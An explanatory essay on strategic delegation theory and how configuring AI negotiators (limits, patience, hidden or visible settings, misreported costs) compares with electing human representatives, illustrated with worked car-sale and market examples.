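# How configuring an AI negotiator differs from electing a representative, and what that does to the incentive to be tough

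## Why would anyone choose a negotiator tougher than themselves?

Strategic delegation means choosing a negotiator whose goals differ from one's own in order to change how the other side behaves. The person or group with something at stake is the principal, and their negotiator is the delegate. A union that sends its most stubborn official to wage talks may be delegating strategically, and so may a district that elects a representative who is less keen on a spending project than its voters are.

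Economists and political scientists developed the theory for human delegates, many of them elected. Delegates now include software. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding. At Maersk, though, a human expert approves the final agreement, according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. Companies configure these negotiators instead of electing them, and it is not obvious that a theory of elected delegates still applies.

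### The power to bind oneself

When a buyer would pay more than the least a seller would take, both prefer any price between those limits to no deal. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have given more ground to save the deal, and the other knows it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, concluded that if the logic of the situation does not determine the price, the tactics may. The tactics he focused on all involve giving up freedom of choice. A seller will keep pressing a buyer who could pay more, but if the buyer really cannot go higher, the seller has to take the offer or lose the sale.

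In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is the ceiling achieves little, because the claim is false and the seller can guess as much. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Paying more than $16,000 would then bring the buyer's total cost above $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The ceiling is now real, and a seller who sees the bet can do no better than accept $16,000 (unless, he adds, the seller is angry enough to withhold the house out of spite). The bet is a commitment, a restriction on one's own later choices that the other side believes will hold.

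Few people can find someone to take a bet like that, so a delegate is more practical. Schelling imagines a board of directors that authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the board gets the house for $16,000, even if every director would have voted to pay $18,000 if necessary.

A delegate with incentives of its own can have a similar effect without any instructions. An insurance company's threat to sue over an accident is more credible than a private motorist's, because the company has a reputation to maintain for future accidents. Incentives can also make a delegate softer than the principal, perhaps without the principal intending it. Some agents, as Schelling mentions in a footnote, earn more from closing a deal than from closing it on good terms, so they have more to fear from a breakdown than the principal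 does.

Schelling did not regard commitment as a sure thing. The seller of the house can look up the third party and offer a small sum for releasing the buyer from the bet, after which the old haggle resumes with one more person in it. The tactic is also open to both sides. He pictures two people who bargain by letter, each of whom signs a final offer before the other's arrives. If the offers are incompatible, neither can move and there is no sale. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, has since turned this contest into a formal model, where the ability to commit comes from the cost of conceding and depends on what the players have demanded. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once in that model, but it also has equilibria with delay. (An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.)

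### A $10,000 car

Suppose a used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, so a sale at any price between the two creates $2,000 of joint gain. Each side sends a delegate with a limit, the worst price the delegate may accept. The buyer's limit is *b*, the seller's is *s*, and both delegates learn both limits. If *b* is at least as high as *s*, they split the difference, and the price is (*b* + *s*)/2. If *b* is lower than *s*, the talks end in an impasse, even though a deal could have benefited both sides.

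| Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $9,000 | $8,000 | $8,500 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $8,500 | $8,000 | $8,250 | $1,750 | $250 |
| $10,000 | $9,500 | $9,750 | $250 | $1,750 |
| $8,500 | $9,500 | none | $0 | $0 |

If both limits are honest, the price is $9,000. If the buyer instead tells the delegate to stop at $9,000, the price falls to $8,500 and the seller receives $500 less. Each dollar off the buyer's limit takes fifty cents off the price, with no penalty until it falls below the seller's limit. A limit like this is the simplest tough configuration, meaning a setting that makes the delegate demand more, or concede less, than the principal would want if negotiating in person.

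The seller can do the same arithmetic. A limit of $8,500 earns the buyer $1,750 against an honest seller, and a limit of $9,500 earns the seller $1,750 against an honest buyer. But if both use these limits, the buyer's delegate can't pay more than $8,500 and the seller's can't accept less than $9,500, so there is no deal and the principals lose the whole $2,000.

The principals are playing a configuration game, in which each move is a choice of settings for a delegate (some papers call it a meta-game). The game has no single solution. Suppose both choose a limit of $9,200. If the buyer sets a lower limit, there is no deal, and if the buyer sets a higher one, the car costs more. If the seller sets a higher limit, there is no deal, and if the seller sets a lower one, the car sells for less. Neither has a reason to change, but the same is true of any other limit they might share between $8,000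 and $10,000. The principals wanted to avoid haggling over the price, but now they have the same problem with the limits.

How tough a negotiator to choose can depend on who commits first. If the buyer fixes a limit of $8,100, and the seller sees it and knows it will not move, the seller does best by setting a limit of exactly $8,100 and gaining $100. If both choose at once, the right degree of toughness depends on whom each expects to meet. Suppose a buyer is choosing between limits of $8,500 and $9,500, and will face either an honest seller or a tough one with a limit of $9,500. The lower limit earns the buyer $1,750 from the honest seller and nothing from the tough one. The higher limit earns $1,250 from the honest seller and $500 from the tough one. The lower, tougher limit does better on average only if more than half of the sellers are honest, so toughness becomes less attractive as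 it spreads.

### Why some voters want a reluctant delegate and others a keen one

Voters rarely give a representative a hard limit, but they can choose someone whose own preferences have the same effect. Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, modelled what happens when many districts do this at once.

The districts have to decide together on a public project, say a railway, and on who pays whom. Each district first picks a delegate, whose type everyone can see. If the railway is worth *v* to the district, it is worth *v* + *d* to the delegate. A delegate with a negative *d* is reluctant, valuing the project less than the district does, and one with a positive *d* is keen. Chance events shift everybody's valuation. A randomly chosen delegate then forms a coalition just large enough to win the vote, and its members bargain over the payments.

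Inside the coalition, a district gains from having a reluctant delegate. Bargaining leaves every delegate with the same net benefit, *S*, by the delegate's own valuation. If the railway is worth *v* to a district and its delegate values it at *v* + *d*, the delegate agrees to pay *v* + *d* − *S*. The district's benefit is *v* minus that payment, or *S* − *d*. A delegate who undervalues the project by a million therefore saves the district a million, by the same tactic Schelling's buyer uses.

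But a delegate has to get into the coalition first. Its organiser wants members who need little compensation for voting yes, so invites the delegates who value the project most. Districts left outside pay the maximum tax and get nothing back. This is why Chari, Jones and Marimon argued in 1997 that voters favour representatives who value public spending more, which seems to directly contradict Schelling.

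According to Harstad, both are right, under different voting rules. When nearly everyone must agree, few districts are left outside the coalition to tax, and the revenue is spread over many members. Exclusion is then unlikely and membership brings little extra, so districts concentrate on the bargaining and send reluctant delegates. When a small majority can decide, its members share the taxes of a large minority. Being left out is then costly, so districts tend to choose delegates who are keen on the project. Weak protection for minorities also favors keen delegates, according to the published version, Harstad's *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (2010). A district that already values the project highly is likely to get into the coalition anyway, so it risks less by sending a reluctant delegate.

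As with the car, a choice that benefits one principal can be wasteful for the group. If delegates shared their districts' preferences, a unanimity rule in this model would approve exactly the projects whose benefits exceed their costs. When districts strategically send reluctant delegates, the same rule rejects some of those projects. Harstad finds that the best rule usually requires less than unanimity, because a lower requirement weakens the incentive to send reluctant delegates.

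The evidence for this is thin. Harstad points to the European Union, where the Council usually needs unanimity or a supermajority and has a reputation for obstructing integration, while the Commission and the Parliament decide by simple majority and seem more enthusiastic about it. This example fits the prediction but hardly tests it. Council members are national politicians first, as Harstad acknowledges, and they may defend the status quo for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

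That second job also limits strategic delegation. If voters choose a minister for being stubborn abroad, the same bias distorts the minister's ordinary decisions at home. In Harstad's extension of the model, voters choose a milder bias when the delegate makes more domestic decisions, because the bias then does more harm.

A car sale needs the consent of both parties, which puts it at the unanimity end of Harstad's range, where a tough delegate should be an advantage. But if a buyer is talking to five dealers and needs only one of them, a dealer whose delegate won't compromise may lose the sale, much as a reluctant district drops out of the coalition. The incentive to choose a tough delegate is therefore conditional even when every delegate is human, and it is strongest when the other side cannot do without one's agreement.

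### What a principal sets in an AI negotiator

Configuring an AI negotiator is more like the board instructing its agent than like picking a candidate. The configuration is everything the principal sets: the model, instructions, limits, patience and tone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between language models, describes the prompt (the written instructions a model receives) as the agent's mandate. In its experiments, the principal also chooses whether the agents may exchange messages or only numerical offers. Commercial systems tend to work from contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules. Pactum, whose agents Walmart uses, says in its guide *Can AI Negotiate* that clients define the guardrails before any conversation with a supplier begins.

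Patience is the clearest example of what changes when a negotiator is configured rather than chosen. In classical bargaining theory, a party's patience depends on its own circumstances. A firm that loses money every week without a contract is impatient and gets worse terms as a result. Liang and Xu point out that delegating to a language model separates the firm's real cost of delay from the patience written into the prompt, which the firm can set however it likes. A firm in a hurry once had to find a person who really did not mind waiting, but it can now configure a delegate to behave that way. Liang and Xu varied this setting for one side while holding the opponent's fixed, and left the game in which both principals choose their settings to future work.

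The used-car example has a commercial counterpart in CarEdge, an American car-buying service whose AI negotiator messages several dealers at once and plays their offers against each other. The buyer says which car to look for, then either reviews every message or lets the agent run on its own. Dealers never see the buyer's name, phone number or email address. The service costs $49.99 per car search while it is in beta testing, compared with $999 for the company's human concierge. It launched in July 2025, and by that September the company counted more than 2,000 paying customers and more than 10,000 deployments of the agent, according to Smith (2025) in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*. Customers then paid $40 for a month of access and, if both counts are right, had each deployed the agent several times on average.

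### Five differences and two conditions

An agent of this kind differs from an elected representative in five ways.

| | Elected representative | AI negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A campaign and a salary; one delegate handles many issues | Often small; a separate delegate for each deal |
| Adjustment | Voters choose among the candidates who stand | The principal sets limit, patience and tone separately |
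| Revision | Usually at the next election | Potentially at any moment, even in mid-negotiation |
| Visibility | Record and speeches are public | The other side may not see the settings |
| Who chooses | A majority | One person or firm |

Some of these differences remove obstacles that the older theory assumed. In Harstad's model, voters are restrained because their choice of representative can also distort domestic decisions. An AI negotiator that handles one purchase makes no domestic decisions, so that restraint disappears. Schelling doubted that a negotiator could stand firm on an hourly wage of $2.07½, since nobody would see why it should not be $2.02¼, and he thought a commitment usually needs a round number or a principle to rest on. A program can be set to hold to an odd figure as easily as a round one, although the other side still has to believe that it will.

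The last row concerns an assumption in Harstad's model, which treats each district as though one calculating person, its median voter, picked the delegate. In a real election, one person's vote almost never decides the outcome, and people may vote to express a view with no thought of a bargaining edge. The assumption of a single strategist is therefore a convenient fiction for a district, but it accurately describes a car buyer with an AI negotiator, who makes the choice alone.

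In Schelling's argument, a delegate's toughness works as a commitment only if the other side knows about it and the principal cannot easily change how tough the delegate is. Economists discuss the first condition as observability, the extent to which the other side knows how the principal chose or configured the delegate.

The car example shows why each condition matters. If the buyer's delegate won't pay more than $8,500 but the seller thinks it will go higher, the seller has no reason to come down from $9,500. A setting that could have lowered the price then leads to an impasse. If the seller knows about the $8,500 limit but also knows that the buyer can log in and raise it, the seller would sensibly refuse and wait for the buyer to do so.

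Elections meet both conditions fairly well, since representatives' views are largely public and their terms usually last for years. The CarEdge buyer seems to meet neither, because the dealer receives messages from an alias and cannot read the instructions behind them, and the company promises buyers that they can pause the search or change direction at any time.

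## What if the other side cannot see how the agent was configured?

It is hard to elect a tough delegate in secret. Voters who want a stubborn representative have to find out which candidate is stubborn, and the other side can learn this from the same speeches, past votes and party labels. Harstad's model assumes that the other side has this information. But a car buyer can type "never go above $8,500" into an AI negotiator without the seller seeing it.

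If the agent announces its limit, the dealer has no more reason to believe it than Schelling's seller had to believe a buyer's bare announcement, because an agent whose real limit is $10,000 can send the same message. Secrecy helps the buyer if the limit really is $10,000 or the buyer needs a car by Friday. But it undermines toughness as a tactic, which works by making the other side give way.

### Why a hidden setting should change nothing

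Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract with a delegate can serve as a commitment when outsiders cannot see it. Under certain conditions, Katz's answer was no: a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with hidden contracts as it has with no delegates at all. (A Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium in the sense already used here.)

A simpler version of the car sale shows why. Suppose the dealer names one final price, either $9,500 or $8,500, and the buyer's agent accepts or rejects it. The car is still worth $10,000 to the buyer and $8,000 to the dealer. The buyer can give the agent an honest limit of $10,000 or a tough one of $8,500.

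| Dealer's price | Agent with honest limit | Agent with tough limit |
|---|---|---|
| $9,500 | Buyer gains $500, dealer $1,500 | No deal |
| $8,500 | Buyer gains $1,500, dealer $500 | Buyer gains $1,500, dealer $500 |

If the dealer can see the agent's limit, the buyer should choose the tough agent. The dealer will ask an honest agent for $9,500 but can ask a tough one for only $8,500, so toughness raises the buyer's gain from $500 to $1,500.

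If the dealer can't see the buyer's limit, the price can still depend on what the dealer expects buyers to do, but not on the limit this buyer has chosen. The buyer therefore has to take the price as given and choose the limit that does best against it. The honest limit does better if the price is $9,500 and equally well if it is $8,500, so the buyer never gains by choosing the tough limit instead.

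The general argument has the same steps. A secret setting cannot change what the other side does, so the best one makes the delegate act as the principal would have acted in person. The same is true for the other principal, so in equilibrium each delegate gives the best response to the other, judged by the principals' true interests. That is also what defines an equilibrium without delegates. Conversely, if two principals have an equilibrium when they play in person, they can instruct their delegates to play it, and neither gains from a secret change. Hidden delegation therefore makes no difference to the predicted outcome of any game that has only one Nash equilibrium, as Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*.

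Katz's conditions are fairly demanding for human delegates. Everyone has to know that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to make an effort, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. A car dealership may have to pay its salespeople a commission to keep them working, and a customer who knows this can guess, without reading any contract, that the salesperson is keen to close the sale. Katz showed that terms adopted only for reasons like motivating the agent can credibly commit the agent as a side effect.

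An AI negotiator doesn't need a commission or insurance against a bad month, so this exception to the result seems to apply less to software than to people. It may still apply to some extent. If a popular model rarely ends a conversation without a deal, however its users prompt it, dealers will learn this from experience. They will then know something about the agent's behaviour, though nothing about the individual buyer's choices.

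### A threat that software will carry out

Under Katz's result, the set of equilibria is unchanged, but the car game has two equilibria. In one, the buyer sets an honest limit and the dealer asks for $9,500. In the other, the buyer sets a tough limit, and the dealer expects this and asks for $8,500. The buyer has no reason to switch to an honest limit, because the agent gets the car for $8,500 either way.

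In theory, the second equilibrium also exists for a buyer who bargains in person. The buyer plans to walk away from $9,500, the dealer believes it, and the price is $8,500. But if the dealer did offer $9,500, walking away would cost the buyer $500, and a dealer who understands that will not believe the plan. Economists usually discard equilibria that depend on threats nobody would want to carry out. An agent with a hard limit does carry out the threat, so delegation can make plausible an equilibrium that would be implausible between people, even though the dealer never sees the limit.

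Koçkesen and Ok developed this point for human delegates. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and the responder can hire a delegate whose contract the proposer cannot read. In some equilibria the proposer thinks the delegate is probably tough and offers $5, which is worthwhile only if the chance that the contract is tough is at least four in five. In others the responder doesn't hire anyone, because the proposer would assume that the delegate was soft and offer $1 anyway. Koçkesen and Ok also argue that paying to hire a delegate can itself signal toughness. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, summarise the general finding that hidden contracts can support all the Nash equilibrium outcomes of the original game, and only those, as long as nobody can renegotiate the contracts.

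Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, showed that when both sides use delegates whose contracts the other side cannot see, a sequential game can end in any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives each player more than that player could secure alone. Some of these outcomes involve cooperation and are better for both players than the one they would reach in person.

A hidden tough setting can work only if the other side already expects it, and an individual buyer has very little influence over that expectation. In the car game, a dealer who asks for $9,500 earns $1,500 from each honest buyer and nothing from a tough one, while a dealer who asks for $8,500 earns $500 from everybody. The dealer does better with the lower price only if more than two thirds of buyers are tough. Below that share, each tough buyer gives up a $500 gain for nothing. Above it, every buyer pays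 $8,500, including those with honest limits. A buyer who secretly goes back to an honest limit then loses nothing, and still gets the car if some dealer happens to ask for more. Buyers as a group would therefore benefit from a reputation for toughness, but no individual buyer has a private reason to maintain it.

The other side can also expect the agent to be soft, which hurts the person using it. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Responders who used a delegate under terms the proposer could not observe got a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a harsh offer. Proposers who used a delegate did better, although they were not using it to commit themselves to anything. The delegates were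 human, and people may have different prejudices about software. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will presume an agent is tough when they cannot see how it was configured.

### Repetition, leaks and instructions

In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) looked for situations where delegation is a useful commitment even though nobody observes it and the principals could have played the game themselves. Its usefulness depends on whether the game repeats, how likely the other side is to observe the delegation, and whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions.

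When two sides negotiate repeatedly, each can learn how the other's agent is configured from how it behaves. If a firm's purchasing agent meets the same supplier every quarter, the supplier can work out roughly where the agent's limit is from the offers it has turned down. A refusal in January may lose a deal the firm wanted, but it may also bring a better offer in April. A person who buys one car from a dealer can lose a deal the same way, but has no later purchase in which the refusal could bring a better offer.

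Some settings also leak, because an employee may talk or the agent may reveal its limit under clever questioning. Suppose the dealer in the car game asks for $9,500 unless they discover that the buyer's limit is tough. An honest limit always earns the buyer $500, while a tough limit earns $1,500 if the dealer discovers it and nothing otherwise. The tough limit is therefore worth choosing only if the chance of discovery is above one in three.

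In the same game, an instruction can tell the delegate in advance to refuse $9,500. An incentive, such as a bonus for each dollar saved below $10,000, leaves the decision to the delegate, who will accept because a small bonus is better than none. The principal can get a refusal from an incentive only by distorting it, perhaps by paying the delegate to walk away. An AI negotiator's configuration often contains both instructions and incentives. A hard limit is an instruction, while "get the best price you can" is more like an incentive. If the settings are hidden, a hard limit seems more likely to have a strategic effect than a general request to be tough, because it guarantees that the agent will refuse offers beyond it.

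### When the other side has a blurred view

A counterpart may also see the configuration, but not clearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the other side observes eliminates the first-mover advantage that a commitment would otherwise give.

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If they choose quantities at the same time, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one firm goes first and the other sees its choice perfectly, the leader produces 1/4, the follower cuts back to 1/8, and the leader earns 1/32, or about 0.031.

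Suppose the follower's reading of the leader's quantity is slightly unreliable, so that any reading might be a mistake. A follower who is certain that the leader produces 1/4 will treat any other reading as an error and produce 1/8 regardless. The leader then does better by producing 3/16 instead of 1/4, and earns about 0.035. The follower can work this out too, so 1/4 and 1/8 are no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in definite quantities is 1/6 and 1/6, the same as if the follower had seen nothing.

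*The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for a follower who can see perfectly but has to pay a small cost to look. A follower who is already sure of the leader's choice won't pay to check it, and the leader can take advantage of that. The result covers firms that compete on price and firms that compete on quantity.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on players choosing one action for certain. If the leader usually produces the large quantity but occasionally does something else, an unexpected signal may be accurate. The follower then has a reason to respond to it, which gives the leader a reason to commit. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium in which the leader varies its action in this way and the outcome is close to that of full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger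 and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, had found a related result for games with many players. Outside special cases, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation remains approximately possible when there is a little noise.

The reply seems right for most practical purposes. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment that varied the quality of the second player's signal across four versions of a game, and it found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment also regains its value once players are less than perfectly rational. Bagwell's argument assumes the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do, but a dealer who receives a message from an unknown buyer's agent has plenty of doubt. Even a poor clue about the agent's limit should therefore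 be useful to the dealer.

Noise about the offers themselves is a separate problem. According to *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, a responder who observes an offer imperfectly must sometimes reject it, even when both sides know each other's preferences, and the risk of rejection rises with the noise. If the responder always accepted, the proposer could offer less and blame the noise. AI negotiators that exchange offers as plain numbers should avoid this problem, even if they hide their settings.

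### Two firms that mislead their own agents

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) provides the clearest case of a private setting whose effects the other side can see. Its running example is the same market, but each firm now has a learning algorithm that chooses its quantity. Each firm reports its production cost to its own agent, and the agents then play against each other for many rounds. The agents minimise regret, which means that over time each does about as well as it could have done with the best single quantity in hindsight. Each agent observes how much the other produces but not the cost the other firm has reported.

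Kolumbus and Nisan show that a firm should not always report its true cost to its agent, even though the agent is trying to maximise the firm's profit and needs the right number to do so.

| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
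| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If firm 1 reports a false cost of 3/8 to its own agent, the agent acts on a cost below the true one and produces too much. This configuration is tough in the sense that the agent takes more of the market than an honestly configured one would. If firm 2's agent kept producing 1/6, firm 1's profit would fall from about 0.028 to 0.024. But firm 2's agent keeps adjusting to the quantities it observes and ends up producing only 1/8, which raises firm 1's profit to 1/32, or about 0.031. These are the same quantities and profit that firm 1 would get by moving first in full view of its rival.

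Katz's argument holds the other side's behaviour fixed while the principal chooses a secret setting, so it does not apply here. The report stays private, but it changes what firm 1's agent does, and over many rounds firm 2's agent responds to that. Neither agent needs to guess the other firm's motives. As Kolumbus and Nisan put it, regret-minimising agents have no "theory of mind", so any strategic thinking has to come from the users.

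Firm 2 can also under-report its cost. When both firms choose their reports optimally, each reports 2/5 and earns 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. If one firm has much lower costs than the other, it may be able to report a cost so low that the rival's agent stops producing, and then the deception does not hurt the remaining firm. With two firms and straight-line demand and costs, honest reports are stable only if one firm would sell nothing anyway or if both have zero costs and so cannot under-report them.

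Economists had already described a version of this with human managers. In theory, owners who compete on quantity gain by tying managers' pay to sales as well as profits, which makes the managers produce more. Potters and Yang (2019) call this a textbook example in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*. But in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, a 2000 working paper, participants playing the owners seldom chose the contract with the sales bonus. This was sensible, because managers with different contracts did not behave as the theory predicts. An owner in this market gains from a tough manager only if the rival responds by producing less. A regret-minimising algorithm does so by construction, but a human manager may not, and it isn't obvious which of them a language model will resemble.

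Misleading one's own agent doesn't always end badly for the group. Kolumbus and Nisan also study a game in which one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and find that misreporting can bring both players close to an outcome they each prefer to the one they would reach by reporting honestly. In games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, each can gain from a false report if the other stays honest, but when both misreport optimally they get the same payoffs as if both had told the truth.

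Their companion work on auctions finds that people who delegate to regret-minimising bidders do best to report their true value in a first-price auction, but gain by misreporting it in a second-price auction. This reverses the standard advice for people who bid for themselves. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the advice is to bid one's true value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays the full bid, so the advice is to bid less than one's true value.

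There is also a much simpler reason to give an agent a false number, which is to steer it toward a better action than it would otherwise take. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, shows that if the other participants' behaviour is held fixed, honesty with an automated proxy is best exactly when the proxy already takes the best action the user could have steered it toward. Suppose a safety rule stops a bidding agent from offering more than 40% of the value its user reports, and the best bid is 50% of the true value. The user should then exaggerate the value by a quarter. Dube imposed such a cap on language models from five providers and found that, with every one of them, honest reports earned the user less than false reports could have.

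Secrecy does not weaken the motive to compensate for an agent that gives in too easily, because that motive has nothing to do with influencing the opponent. A buyer willing to pay $10,000 who gives an AI negotiator a limit of $9,000 may be trying to extract a concession from the dealer, or may only be compensating for the agent. The limit looks the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell from a batch of prompts how common strategic delegation is.

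### A scale from hidden to visible

Kolumbus and Nisan do not consider settings that the other side sees only some of the time, but their market model extends easily to that case. Suppose that with probability *p* both agents see both settings, and otherwise neither sees the other's. The agents now choose quantities only once, so they have no past play to learn from.

Let *A* be *a*, the price when nobody produces anything, minus the true unit cost. Here *A* is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Firm 1 under-reports its cost by *d*₁ and firm 2 by *d*₂.

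If the agents see both settings, firm 1's agent produces (*A* + 2*d*₁ − *d*₂)/3, and the firm earns (*A* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/3 on each unit. Its profit is the product of the two. As *d*₁ increases, that profit changes at a rate of (*A* − 4*d*₁ − *d*₂)/9, which is positive when both firms are honest. So if the rival will see the setting, a firm can raise its profit by under-reporting a little.

If the settings are hidden, firm 2's agent produces some quantity *Q* that does not depend on *d*₁. Firm 1's agent responds with (*A* − *Q* + *d*₁)/2, and the firm earns ((*A* − *Q*)² − *d*₁²)/4. This profit changes with *d*₁ at a rate of −*d*₁/2, so any under-report lowers it, which is Katz's result again.

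Each firm chooses its report before knowing which case will arise, so it weighs the two effects by their probabilities and stops where they cancel. The first-order conditions for the two firms are:

*p*(*A* − 4*d*₁ − *d*₂)/9 − (1 − *p*)*d*₁/2 = 0

*p*(*A* − 4*d*₂ − *d*₁)/9 − (1 − *p*)*d*₂/2 = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that *d*₁ = *d*₂. Writing *d* for both and solving gives *d* = 2*pA*/(9 + *p*).

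| Chance that the agents see both settings (*p*) | Under-report (*d*) | Reported cost | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0278 |
| 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.473 | 0.0261 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.447 | 0.0242 |
| 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.423 | 0.0222 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.0200 |

In the top row both firms report honestly, and in the bottom row both report 2/5. In between, toughness rises almost in a straight line with visibility. There is no threshold like the one-in-three chance in the car game, because a firm can shade its report by a very small amount, whereas the buyer had to choose between two limits that were far apart. Even a small chance of a leak justifies a little toughness, because the loss if the setting stays hidden grows with the square of the shading and is negligible at first, while the gain if the setting is seen grows in proportion to the shading.

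This differs sharply from Bagwell's result because the uncertainty is of a different kind. An agent in this calculation sometimes sees nothing, but when it sees the rival's setting it has no doubt about it, whereas Bagwell's follower always sees something and can always dismiss it as a mistake. A prompt that leaks in full one time in ten may therefore strengthen a principal's bargaining position more than a signal that is nearly always right but that everyone has learned to dismiss.

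The direction of the distortion also depends on the type of competition. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied public contracts that the parties can secretly renegotiate. They found that the commitment effect depends on both how the agents' actions interact and how a rival's actions directly affect the principal. A rival responds to aggression by producing less when firms compete on quantity, but when they compete on price, it usually responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, so a firm may prefer to look soft.

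For example, suppose each firm's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half the rival's price, and production costs nothing. If the settings are honest and both agents can see them, each firm charges about 0.67 and earns 0.444. If one firm tells its agent that each unit costs 0.09, its agent raises the price to 0.71 and the rival's agent responds by charging 0.68. The firm that exaggerated its cost then earns 0.446, and its rival earns 0.461. Hiding the settings also removes this gain, which in this market keeps prices lower for customers.

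Haggling over a single price is closer to the quantity case. The best reply to a firm limit is to concede, as the car's owner did in accepting $8,100 from a buyer who would not go higher. Hidden settings should therefore reduce the incentive to be tough in most two-party negotiations, although secrecy could remove a reason for sellers who compete on price to be gentle.

### One-off deals and repeated dealing

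The CarEdge buyer's configuration is mostly hidden from the dealer, who receives messages from an alias and will probably never sell that person another car. The dealer cannot infer much from the agent's refusals, because an agent with a generous limit can also turn down the first two offers. A tough limit therefore brings little strategic benefit and risks losing a worthwhile purchase. A buyer may still want to make an overly accommodating agent tougher, but only enough to match the buyer's own wishes.

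The dealership may still negotiate with the same service's agents many times. After fifty conversations, it could have a fair idea of how they usually behave, even if it never learns who sent them. One customer's secret toughness would hardly affect that impression, but the company that writes the default settings could affect it a great deal, so the company has a motive for toughness that its individual customers lack.

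Advertising auctions and automated trading, the applications that Kolumbus and Nisan have in mind, are close to the case where each side can see how the other's agent was configured. The same algorithms may meet thousands of times, and each can adjust to the others' behavior without seeing their settings, so keeping a prompt or a reported value confidential does little to hide its effects. In the quantity market, the long-run averages are the same as if each agent had read the other's instructions from the start.

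Supplier negotiations such as Walmart's fall in between. The parties may deal with each other for years, so a supplier has time to learn that the buyer's agent really does walk away. But Kolumbus and Nisan's theory describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, and even their example simulation of a small game ran for 50,000 rounds. A supplier that renews its contract once a year will see perhaps ten refusals in a decade. Costs and demand will have changed between renewals, and the agent's settings may have changed too, so last year's refusal is only weak evidence about this year's limit.

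## What if the configuration can be changed at any moment?

Even a limit that the dealer can see gives the buyer little bargaining power if the buyer can easily raise it. Suppose the dealer knows that the buyer's agent has a limit of $8,500 and names a final price of $9,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, so raising the limit and buying the car leaves the buyer $1,000 better off than no deal. The buyer will raise it unless the expense, delay or penalties of doing so outweigh that $1,000. A dealer who can estimate these can tell in advance whether the limit will hold.

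The same cost determines how tough a limit can usefully be. Suppose the buyer values the car at $10,000 and changing the limit costs $1,000. A limit of $9,000 will hold, because at any higher price the buyer would gain less than $1,000 by giving in. The buyer gets the car for $9,000 and is $1,000 better off. A limit of $8,500 does worse, because the dealer can ask for just under $9,000, and the buyer then pays $1,000 to change the limit and is left with almost nothing. A buyer who values the car at *v* and must pay *k* to change the limit should therefore not set it below *v* − *k*.

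Schelling's house buyer, with a $5,000 forfeit, passes this test. With a forfeit of only $3,000, the seller could ask for nearly $17,000.

For someone using a service like CarEdge, changing the limit takes perhaps a minute at a keyboard, so the lowest limit the buyer will stick to is a few dollars under $10,000. But if the buyer is on a plane and out of reach until eight, and the dealer has another customer coming at six, the limit is effectively permanent. The same is true when AI agents run without consulting their users, as they did in the Project Deal experiment.

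### Voters cannot edit their representative

A district that regrets its choice of representative during a negotiation usually has to wait for the next election. Some places let voters recall a representative early, but they have to organise a campaign and win a vote, and the other side may have left by then. The fixed term therefore makes it harder for the district to back down, as the $5,000 bet does for the house buyer.

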